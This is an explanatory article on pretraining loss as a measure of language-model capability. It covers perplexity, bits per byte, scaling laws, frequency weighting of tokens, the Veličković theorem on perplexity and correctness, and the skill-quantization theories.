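# Pretraining loss as a capability index weighted by token frequency

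## What pretraining loss measures and why it is used to track progress

Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The loss is the average prediction error, so lower is better. Researchers watch it while they train a model and use it to compare models built years apart. They take a falling loss as a sign that models are becoming more capable or that training methods are becoming more efficient.

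### Predicting the next token

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An entry in that vocabulary is a token type, and each appearance of it in a text is a token occurrence, so "the cat and the dog" has two occurrences of the type "the". The loss is an average over occurrences.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe the procedure. At each position in a text the model takes in all the tokens so far and puts out a probability for every type in the vocabulary. In their toy example, with a vocabulary of four words, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The next word is in fact "all". The error at this position is minus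 the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, −ln 0.44, or 0.82. The other three probabilities do not enter. The model then moves on one position, with the true word in place whatever it had predicted, and the process repeats. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the loss is the average of these errors:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) is the probability of the token at position t, given everything before it. The error is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An error of zero means the model was certain and right. Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 nats, and the error grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

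Take the sentence "Six times seven is 42." and suppose that a model gives its six tokens the following (invented) probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Error in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| times | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| seven | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 42 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The errors add up to 10.82, and dividing by six gives a loss of 1.80 nats per token. The first word has the largest error because a sentence can begin in many ways.

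Researchers normally compute the loss on held-out text, meaning text excluded from the training data, because a model trained on the test sentences would give them misleadingly high probabilities. The choice of held-out text also matters. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an earlier chapter of the same book, advises testing on the kind of language the model is meant for. For example, a model for transcribing chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures.

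### Perplexity and bits per byte

Many publications report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. For the sentence above it is e^1.80, or about 6.1. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among, on average. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language of three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it gives most of the words a high probability. Three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* were tested on further text from the newspaper. The model that used no context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the preceding word had 170, and the one that used the preceding two words had 109. Some charts instead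 show "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

Both numbers depend on the tokenizer. If a different tokenizer splits "42" into "4" and "2", and the model still gives the whole sentence the same probability, the total error stays at 10.82 nats but is now divided by seven tokens. The loss drops from 1.80 to 1.55, although the model predicts no better. Perplexities are therefore comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that a comparison across the change may need a correction.

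The usual remedy is to divide by a quantity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, divides the total error in bits (logarithms to base 2) by the number of bytes in the raw text to get bits per byte. A byte is roughly one English letter. The example sentence has 22 bytes and a total error of 15.6 bits, so its error is 0.71 bits per byte under either tokenizer.

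This unit comes from data compression. A model that predicts a text well can be used to compress it into a small file, and the model's total error in bits is the smallest possible size of that file, not counting the model itself. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. On a sample of English news from 2026, Greene found that the standard compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80, and a model of the same family with 14 billion parameters needed 0.60. On *Finnegans Wake*, James Joyce's novel in a largely private language, the larger model needed 1.87, about three times its loss on the news sample.

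### The floor and the scaling law

Part of that difference comes from the texts themselves. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because most texts could continue in more than one way. In a long record of fair coin tosses, for example, the best any model can do is to give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, for an average loss of 0.69 nats per toss. This floor is the entropy of the text. A model that gives heads 0.9 every time will average 1.20 nats. The extra 0.51 comes from the model's mistake and is called the reducible loss, the only part that better models can remove.

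For ordinary text nobody knows the floor directly. Researchers infer it from the way the loss falls as they train with more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations. The pattern is regular enough to have the name of a scaling law, and a common form of it is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

Here C is the training compute, E is the floor, and A and a are positive constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The loss is the sum of a part that no amount of compute removes and a reducible part that shrinks by the same proportion each time compute grows by the same factor. As an example with invented values, suppose E is 1.5, the reducible loss is now 1.0, and a is 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the total falls from 2.50 to 2.39. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.29. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million times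 the original compute. Small differences in loss can therefore reflect very large differences in compute.

According to the 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted a power law to the losses of smaller models on code from its internal codebase and used it to accurately predict the final loss of GPT-4, a far larger model.

### Base models and post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues texts well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers get it to do so in post-training, which covers everything they do to the model after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into two stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In preference alignment, they give it pairs of responses, one of which has been marked as better, usually by people, and train it to produce the better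 kind. Preference alignment often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs instead of showing it the next token. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and this has produced much of the recent progress in reasoning.

Pretraining loss describes only the base model, so two products built on the same base model have the same pretraining loss, even if one can do much more for a user than the other.

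Measures of capability, by contrast, mostly describe models after post-training. They rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI fits a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to a model's results on many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) scores about 147, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) scores nearly 159. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best available score rises by 16.6 points a year.

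### Measuring progress in units of compute

A newer model may be better because its developers used more compute or because they found a better method. To separate the two, researchers measure how much compute the better method saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) formally defines this compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f, the gain is f. A method that needs a third as much compute therefore has a gain of 3. The definition allows the gain to depend on C, since an innovation may save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. When it does, a single figure for the gain holds only at one scale.

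The definition doesn't specify what "the same level of performance" means. It could be a score on a mathematics exam, but in most of this research it is a level of loss. For example, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, WikiText and the Penn Treebank. They asked how the compute needed to reach a given loss had changed over the years.

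Loss is a practical measure of progress because it changes smoothly. A benchmark question is usually marked right or wrong, so a weak model may improve for a long time while still getting every question wrong. The probability it gives the right token can rise gradually, and averaging over many tokens removes most of the chance variation. OpenAI gave this reason for using loss in its GPT-4 forecast, calling it "less noisy than other measures". In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han compared models trained on different bodies of text. They judged that loss on a fixed text would not be a fair comparison, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. The results were noisier, and they had to repeat training runs to get tighter estimates.

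Loss is also cheap. Nobody has to write questions, grade answers or build an application around the model; any text will do, because the text supplies its own correct answers. And it exists for practically every language model. A program from the 1990s that counts pairs of words will score nothing on a modern programming test, but it does assign probabilities, and so it has a loss. (The exception is a model that gives some token in the text a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z but is otherwise as capable as one likes.)

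There is reason to expect lower loss to go with greater ability, because predicting text can take knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word takes different kinds of knowledge to predict. "The square root of 4 is 2" takes arithmetic, and a sentence that ends by naming who wrote *A Room of One's Own* takes a fact about literature. A model that predicts all such endings well must have learned some of each kind. In practice, lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on tasks but does not guarantee it, so Jurafsky and Martin recommend confirming any improvement in perplexity on a real task where possible.

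In November 2026, Pachocki released OpenAI's loss curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The curve covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, by Cotra and Denain's count. In December, Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's curve and a list of reservations.

### Loss as an index

An index combines many numbers into one. A familiar example is the consumer price index, which governments use to measure inflation. It is a weighted average of thousands of monthly price changes, in which each item's weight is its share of household spending. Suppose households spend 60 per cent of their money on rent, 35 per cent on food and 5 per cent on medicine. If the price of medicine doubles, the index rises by 5 per cent. If rents rise by 10 per cent, the index rises by 6 per cent. The index is correct in both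 cases, but someone who depends on medicine would learn little about their own situation from it.

Pretraining loss is likewise a weighted average of prediction errors over all the kinds of token in a text. The weight of each kind is its occurrence share, the fraction of all token occurrences that belong to it. A statistical office deliberately uses spending shares as weights because they reflect what households need and want. The weights in the loss depend on how often people write each kind of thing and which texts somebody collected, and nobody chose them to reflect how much a skill is worth.

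If an improved model learned to multiply and gave "42" a probability of 1 instead of 0.25, its loss on the sentence about six times seven would fall by 0.23 nats. The loss would fall by the same amount for a model that still could not multiply but had a better sense of how sentences begin, and so gave "Six" a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.01. No one could tell from the loss alone which model had learned arithmetic. If the sentence were in a 600-token document with no other sums, learning to multiply would lower the loss on the document by only about 0.002 nats.

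Whether real losses hide gains of this kind depends on the properties of real text and models. To use the loss as an index of capability, or to measure algorithmic progress with it, we need to know which capabilities it includes and how much weight each one gets.

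## How token frequencies become the weights of the index

The loss on a text is a sum of errors, one for each token occurrence, divided by the number of occurrences. Since the order of adding makes no difference to a sum, anyone can sort the occurrences into groups, average the errors within each group, and then combine the averages. Suppose the text has T occurrences, and group i contains nᵢ of them with a mean error of Lᵢ. The errors in that group add up to nᵢ · Lᵢ. Adding up all the groups and dividing by T gives

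L = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ, with wᵢ = nᵢ / T

Here wᵢ is group i's share of occurrences. The equation holds exactly for any model and any text, as long as every occurrence belongs to exactly one group. The choice of groups determines how informative the equation is.

### Grouping by type, by context and by domain

The simplest grouping puts all occurrences of the same type together. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, does this by writing the loss as an average of the losses on individual words, weighted by how often each word occurs. Kim trained small models on the same text with vocabularies of between 24,000 and 196,000 types. Going from the smallest vocabulary to the largest lowered the overall loss from 3.179 to 3.136 nats. The loss fell by about 0.1 nats on the 2,500 most frequent words but rose from 11.183 to 13.399 on the 20,000 rarest. The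 overall loss still improved because the 2,500 frequent words make up about three quarters of the text.

However, the frequency of a word is a poor guide to the frequency of a skill. "The" is one of the most heavily weighted words in the index, but a use of it that requires a particular skill can have almost no weight. Anyone who knows the phrase "at the end of the day" can supply the second "the" without thinking. But in a proof containing the sentence "Let x be the root of f", the choice between "the" and "a" depends on whether the preceding lines have shown that f has only one root. Suppose that a model unable to follow the argument gives "the" a probability of 0.5, for an error of 0.69 nats, and that a model able to follow it gives 0.9, for an error of 0.11. If a text of a million tokens has 50,000 occurrences of "the", and 50 of them are of this kind, the better model's mean loss is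 lower by only 0.0006 nats on "the" and 0.00003 nats on the whole text.

Rare words can mislead in the other direction. An unusual surname is hard to predict when it first appears in an article but easy the fifth time, when the model only has to copy it, and grouping tokens by type averages the two cases.

A finer grouping treats each combination of a context c and a next token v as a separate item:

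L = Σ w(c, v) · (−ln p(v | c))

The weight w(c, v) is the share of all token occurrences in which token v follows context c. Each pair of context and token is a separate item, so "the" in a stock phrase and "the" in a proof have their own weights. But almost every context longer than a few words occurs only once, which would make the list of items nearly as long as the text. To learn about skills from the list, someone has to judge which contexts call for the same skill. Any figure for the weight of reasoning in the loss therefore depends partly on which tokens are counted as reasoning.

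Researchers also group text by domain, such as computer code, encyclopedia articles or discussion forums. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), each training sample comes from domain i with probability hᵢ, so the loss on the mixture is the average of the domain losses weighted by these probabilities. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes these training proportions, which developers can choose, from a second set of weights for how important each domain is in the text they want the model to predict well. Developers then look for the training proportions that give the lowest loss on that target text.

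Domains can be weighted by how much someone values them, but the tokens within each domain are still weighted by frequency. Suppose mathematics makes up 10 per cent of a test set, and 5 per cent of the mathematics tokens require a step of reasoning to predict, while the rest are notation, restatement and connecting words. The tokens that require reasoning then make up 0.5 per cent of the test set. They would make up only 5 per cent even if the test set were all mathematics.

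### Shares of the text, of the loss and of the improvement

The following example uses invented values for a text with three kinds of token. Common text can be predicted from grammar and familiar phrases, names and facts require specific knowledge, and reasoning steps have to be worked out.

| Group | Occurrence share | Mean loss in nats | Contribution to the loss | Loss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
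| Common text | 90% | 1.5 | 1.35 | 74% |
| Names and facts | 9% | 5.0 | 0.45 | 25% |
| Reasoning steps | 1% | 2.0 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Whole text | 100% | | 1.82 | 100% |

Names and facts have a loss share almost three times their occurrence share because they are hard to predict. But a group with a high loss share won't necessarily contribute much to progress. A text full of coin tosses, for example, would always have a large loss share, since no model can average below 0.69 nats per toss.

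When two models are compared on the same test text, each group contributes wᵢ times the fall in its loss Lᵢ, and the overall loss falls by the sum of these contributions. Suppose a new model has a loss of 1.47 on common text, 4.5 on names and facts, and 1.0 on reasoning steps. The three groups lower the overall loss by 0.027, 0.045 and 0.010 nats respectively, or 0.082 in total. Common text has the most tokens and the largest share of the loss, but it accounts for only 33 per cent of the improvement, compared with 55 per cent for names and facts and 12 per cent for reasoning steps. A group's share of the improvement can also be negative, as it was for the rarest words in Kim's experiment.

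A group of tokens can lower the overall loss by at most the amount it adds, because no token's loss can fall below zero. In this example, reasoning steps add 0.02 nats, so predicting them all perfectly would lower the overall loss by 0.02 nats.

### What a fall in loss is worth in compute

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. To convert a fall in loss into compute, start from the scaling law, in which the reducible loss after training with compute C is R = A · C^(−a). An innovation lowers the loss by δ, which leaves a reducible loss of R − δ. To reach the same loss without the innovation, developers would have to multiply their compute by some factor k. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible loss by k^(−a), so k must satisfy

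R · k^(−a) = R − δ

Solving for k gives

k = (R / (R − δ))^(1/a)

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) allows for the same step when measuring improvements made after training. With results at enough scales, researchers can fit a scaling law to the models without an improvement and use it to estimate the gain directly.

The examples below use R = 0.30 and a = 0.15. The exponent 1/a is 6.7, so k is very sensitive to small changes in loss. For small δ, k is close to 1 + δ/(a · R), so a 0.001 nat fall in loss is equivalent to about 2 per cent more compute.

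Both values are realistic. The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues and has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data behind this law from a published chart and found that the original estimates fitted it poorly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their own fit has α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, compared with 0.339 and 0.285 in the original. If developers divide their compute optimally between parameters and data, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β) (*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, 2026), which is about 0.18 with the corrected values and 0.15 with the original ones. Under the corrected law, a model with about 11 billion parameters and 20 training tokens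 per parameter has a reducible loss of 0.30.

Falls of a few hundredths of a nat are also realistic. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, the models' loss on that sample fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made this kind of conversion for several model designs in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They fitted a scaling law to each design and compared the compute that two designs needed to reach the same loss. One design, which adds layers partway through training, had a compute gain of 1.30 over a standard model at 10^18 arithmetic operations and 1.55 at 10^20. The gain grew because this design had a larger exponent, so its loss fell faster as compute increased.

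The same experiments show that a small difference in loss can change a conclusion. Another design also had a better exponent than the standard model, but only with training settings chosen for it. When Chen and colleagues reused the standard model's settings, the loss of a small model of this design rose by 0.0078, and the advantage in the exponent disappeared across the range of sizes.

### The same improvements under different weights

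Suppose that researchers find a method that halves the loss on reasoning steps, from 2.0 to 1.0 nats, and leaves everything else unchanged. Reasoning steps are 1 per cent of the text, so the overall loss falls by 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01 nats. The gain is

k = (0.30 / 0.29)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.25

Another method cuts the loss on common text by 3 per cent, from 1.5 to 1.455 nats. Common text is 90 per cent of the tokens, so the overall loss falls by 0.90 × 0.045 = 0.0405 nats, and the gain is

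k = (0.30 / 0.2595)^(1/0.15) ≈ 2.6

A slight improvement in predicting ordinary prose lowers loss far more than a large improvement in reasoning does. Even predicting every reasoning step perfectly would yield a gain of only about 1.6.

Now the text changes while the models stay the same. Reasoning steps rise to 10 per cent of the tokens, common text drops to 81 per cent, and names and facts stay at 9 per cent. For simplicity, R stays at 0.30.

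| Improvement | Reasoning steps are 1% of the text | Reasoning steps are 10% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the loss on reasoning steps | δ = 0.01, k ≈ 1.25 | δ = 0.10, k ≈ 15 |
| Cut the loss on common text by 3% | δ = 0.0405, k ≈ 2.6 | δ = 0.0365, k ≈ 2.4 |

The order has reversed. People testing the same models would conclude that the method for common text was the bigger advance if they used the original text, and the smaller one if they used the new text.

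For any R and a, a larger δ gives a larger k, so the method with the larger δ always ranks first. If names and facts stay at 9 per cent of the tokens, the two methods tie when reasoning steps make up about 3.9 per cent. The method for common text has the larger gain below that share, and the method for reasoning has the larger gain above it.

The sizes of the gains depend on R, which would change with the weights because it is also a weighted average. Suppose the reducible loss is 1.5 nats on reasoning steps, 0.15 on common text and 1.67 on names and facts. These average to 0.30 under the original weights and 0.42 under the new ones. With R at 0.42, the method for reasoning has a gain of about 6 instead of 15, and the method for common text about 1.8 instead of 2.4. The reversal remains, but much of the factor of 15 comes from holding R fixed.

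For real models, R is also uncertain because nobody observes the floor directly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 nats in their original scaling law, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 1.82 using data from the same training runs. Lowering the floor by 0.12 nats raises an R of 0.30 to 0.42. If a stays the same, that change alone reduces the gain for common text under the original weights from 2.6 to 2.0.

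### When the weights make no difference

The weights affect the index only if the reducible loss on different kinds of token shrinks by different proportions. If Rᵢ is the reducible loss on group i, the total is R = Σ wᵢ · Rᵢ. When every Rᵢ falls by 10%, R also falls by 10%, whatever the weights are. With a = 0.15, the gain is then (1/0.9)^(1/0.15), or about 2.0, on any mixture of the groups. In that case, the loss on common text alone would be enough to track progress in reasoning.

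People can agree on which of two models is better without agreeing on the weights. If one model has a lower loss on every group of tokens, it has a lower overall loss under any weights, though the size of the gap may depend on them. The weights can change the ranking only if each model has a lower loss than the other on at least one group.

Models that differ only in scale may improve almost in step. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) describes the loss on different test texts with the same form of scaling law, in which each text has its own floor and the loss falls towards it as developers add parameters and data. Under this law, the losses on different texts fall together. But the law describes averages over whole texts, which could hide a difference between reasoning steps and the words around them. The floor also depends on the training data, so models trained on different data need not improve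 in step. A new training method could also break the pattern if it helps with some kinds of token more than others.

### A token the model never predicts

A group of tokens that makes up a small share of the text can normally have only a limited effect on the loss. But if a model assigns zero probability to a token that appears in the text, the error on that token is infinite, and multiplying it by any weight above zero still gives an infinite loss.

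The earlier example of the letter "Z" comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Its *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) responds to OpenAI's suggestion that developers agree not to train models below a certain perplexity. A company could nominally comply by building a model that never writes "Z" but is otherwise as strong as the company likes. Larsen and colleagues thought this trick would be obvious, but that subtler versions probably exist and would take competent technical auditors to catch.

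As *Language Models* (2023) notes, ordinary language models in practice give every token a probability above zero, so frequency matters again. Suppose that one token in 10,000 contains "Z" and that a model gives each of these tokens a probability of 10^(−12). The loss on each is 27.6 nats, which adds only 0.0028 nats to the average loss. If the probability were 10^(−100), the loss on each would be 230 nats and the addition 0.023 nats, more than twice the effect of halving the loss on reasoning steps in the original example.

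### A single mistake in a long text

Most mistakes are far less extreme, and they barely change the average loss over a long text. Suppose a proof of 2,000 tokens depends on whether one sign is plus or minus, and the model gives the correct sign a probability of 0.01. The loss on that token is 4.6 nats, which raises the average over the proof by 0.0023. In a proof of 20,000 tokens, it would raise the average by 0.00023. At either length, a model writing the proof would probably get the sign wrong, and the proof would fail.

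Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem of this kind in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They study a simple task in which the model receives a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and must reproduce the string exactly. The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for language models, if their method of encoding token positions meets a mathematical condition called compactness, as most common methods do. The model always outputs the symbol to which it assigns the highest probability, and its probabilities never fall below some small positive number, which rules out infinite errors.

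Suppose the model can correctly copy the first N bits of some infinite string α for every N, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ < 1/2. Then for any ε > 0 and every sufficiently large N, there is another N-bit string β that the model copies incorrectly, even though its loss on β is at most −ln(1 − γ) + ε. If the model is certain of every bit when it copies α, so that γ = 0, its loss on these incorrectly copied strings approaches zero as N grows.

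Pasten and colleagues (2025) had already proved that these models respond almost identically to two inputs of equal length if the inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. The proof applies this theorem to the first N bits of α and a copy, β, with one bit flipped. The two strings differ in a fraction 1/N of their positions, so for large enough N the model responds to β almost as it does to α. Its most probable output at every position is still the bit from α, which is wrong at the flipped position. The error there is finite, so dividing it by N makes it arbitrarily small as N grows. The errors at the other positions are almost the same as they were for α.

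For example, suppose the model gives each bit of α a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.0101 nats per bit. At the flipped bit, it gives the correct value a probability of about 0.01, for a loss of 4.6 nats. If N is 1,000 and the theorem applies at that length, the average loss on β is about 0.0146 nats per bit. At 100,000 bits, it rounds to 0.0101. The model would therefore have a very low loss on a test set made up entirely of such strings, even though it had copied none of them correctly.

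Averaging also affects training. Veličković and colleagues show that as the loss on α approaches zero, the training signal from β does too. The training procedure uses this signal to adjust the model's parameters, so it has less and less information for correcting the mistake.

They tested the prediction with a string of zeros as α and the same string ending in a one as β. In a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, the losses on the two strings converged as the strings got longer. The model remained likely to copy α correctly, but its chance of copying β correctly fell sharply. Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, followed the same overall trend, but noisily. Its vocabulary is much larger than the task's three symbols, and it sometimes started a new line or ended its answer too early.

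The theorem proves that strings of this kind exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are in ordinary text or how long they must be for a particular model. It also concerns the loss when the model reads back its own outputs, whereas in pretraining the model is always given the true preceding tokens.

The theorem also assumes that the model always chooses the most probable symbol, but many systems sample from the model's probabilities instead. With sampling, the probability of at least one error in copying N bits of α is at most N · γ. If N · γ is small and the string is long enough, the model will probably answer β with α, and the conclusion still holds. If N · γ is small but the string is too short, the theorem gives no prediction for β. If N · γ is large, the model may not copy α reliably.

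### Confidence and accuracy

Averaging is only part of the problem, according to Veličković and colleagues. The logarithm can also favour a less accurate model when there is just one token to predict. They consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction q of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is

L = −q · ln c − (1 − q) · ln(1 − c)

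A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.80 has a loss of 0.50 nats. A more accurate model that is right 85 per cent of the time but gives its answers a probability of 0.99 has a higher loss of 0.70, because each wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 nats. At that level of confidence, it would have to be right about 89 per cent of the time to match the first model's loss. Loss can also improve as accuracy falls if a model starts out underconfident. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.60 has a loss of 0.55. If its confidence rises to 0.80 while its accuracy drops to 85 per cent, its loss falls to 0.43.

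To see how often this happens, they trained a Transformer to say whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The training strings had up to 16 bits. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested every copy. On new strings of the training lengths, copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so copies with higher loss tended to be more accurate. The most accurate copy on the long strings had one of the highest losses and was one of the most confident.

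## Theories in which models learn common skills first and rare ones later

The weights in the loss matter only if a model improves at different rates on different kinds of token. Several theories of the scaling law imply that it does. In these theories, a model learns what is common in its training text before what is rare, and the smooth fall in loss is the sum of many separate steps.

### Zipf's law

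Zipf's law describes how unevenly people use words. If we rank the words of a large text from most to least common, the frequency of the word at rank i is roughly proportional to 1/i. So if the most common word makes up 6 per cent of the text, the tenth makes up about 0.6 per cent and the thousandth about 0.006 per cent. A more general form fits many other kinds of data:

fᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α))

The larger α is, the faster the frequencies fall. When α is small, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the items far down the list are each very rare but so numerous that together they make up a good part of the text.

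Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, showed how such a distribution can produce a scaling law, using about the simplest learner possible. Each training example is a feature, such as a word, with its correct label. The learner stores every pair. It answers correctly if it has met the feature before and makes an error if the feature is new. Suppose feature i has frequency θᵢ. The chance that it is missing from n training examples and then turns up in the next one is θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n, so the expected error is

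E(n) = Σ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)^n

With 100 equally common features, the error falls exponentially, to 37 per cent after 100 examples and below 1 per cent after 500. With Zipf-distributed features it falls much more slowly, in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)), where n is the number of examples. If α is 1, a hundred times as many examples cut the error to a tenth. When n is large, the learner has stored all the common features, and most of its remaining errors come from features with a frequency of about 1/n.

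*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues that the shape of a learning curve reflects the data more than the learner, in factories and people as well as in language models. On this account, an exponential curve indicates situations of similar frequency, and a power law indicates a heavy tail of rare ones. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) likewise attributes scaling laws to increasingly rare features in natural data. But a power law alone is weak evidence for Zipf's law, because Hutter found that even frequencies that shrink exponentially with rank produce one, with the error proportional to 1/n. Real models improve much more slowly than that, which does point to a heavy tail.

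Hutter's learner cannot reason. Storing that six times seven is 42 does not help it answer six times eight. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives scaling laws for another very limited system, which predicts each token from the one before it and has too little capacity to represent every token well. With Zipf-distributed tokens, the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. A smooth power-law decline in loss is therefore no evidence that a model is learning to reason.

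### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea from memorised features to skills. They assume that what a model knows comes in separate units, which they call quanta. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and the model has either learned it or not. A well-trained model learns the quanta that lower the loss most before the others. Finally, the frequencies with which prediction calls on them follow a power law. The chance that a random token requires the kth skill is

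p_k = k^(−(1+α)) / ζ(1+α)

where ζ(1+α) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the simplest version, each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the token from b to a. Every skill saves the same amount each time it is needed, so the most useful skills are simply the most common ones. A model that has learned the first n skills has a loss of a on the tokens that need them and b on all the others:

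L(n) = a + (b − a) · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(1+α)) · n^(−α)

The loss has a floor of a. The reducible loss above it comes from skills the model has not yet learned, and it falls as a power of n. Michaud and colleagues also obtained exact or approximate power laws under other assumptions about a and b, including one in which rarer skills reduce the loss more per use.

For a numerical example, let α be 1 and let each skill save 1 nat per use.

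| Skills learned | Share of tokens that need the last one | Reducible loss left, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0061% | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.000061% | 0.00061 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the reducible loss to about a tenth, although every skill arrives in a single jump.

A scaling law requires a link between the number of skills learned, n, and the size of the model or its training data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters and the loss falls with the same exponent, α. For data, if a model needs 100 examples to learn a skill, it needs about 16,000 training samples to learn the tenth skill in the table and 1.6 million to learn the hundredth. Learning ten times as many skills therefore takes a hundred times as much data, which gives a data exponent of α/(1+α),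 the same as Hutter's.

### Tests on artificial tasks and real text

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to which the theory should apply. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one a small network reads 100 bits and must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Some subtasks come up far more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped sharply. The network learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and its average loss fell smoothly. But rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. A subtask one hundredth as common as another should have taken 100 times as long, but the fitted trend gives about 40 times.

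The results were less clear on real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models, a family of openly available language models of different sizes, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it dropped at several. This could mean that several skills help to predict the same token. It could also mean that learning is gradual rather than divided into separate units. The team says its assumption that skills are discrete is probably its riskiest.

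Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure how often a model uses each skill. They took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted well and grouped those on which further training would push the model's parameters in similar directions. One group consisted of tokens that continue a sequence of numbers. Ranked from largest to smallest, the groups shrank as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicts 1.08, given that the Pythia models' loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083. They put the uncertainty of their estimate at 0.2 or more, so they count this as rough agreement. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1.

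The prediction is also uncertain because it depends on whether the scaling law subtracts a floor from the loss. The exponent of 0.083 describes the whole loss. The scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to other models subtracts a floor, and its exponent of 0.348 for parameters would imply a frequency exponent of 1.35. The measured 1.24 is compatible with either, but the two values of α have very different implications. To halve its reducible loss, a model would have to learn about 4,200 times as many skills if α is 0.083, but only about 7 times as many if α is 0.348.

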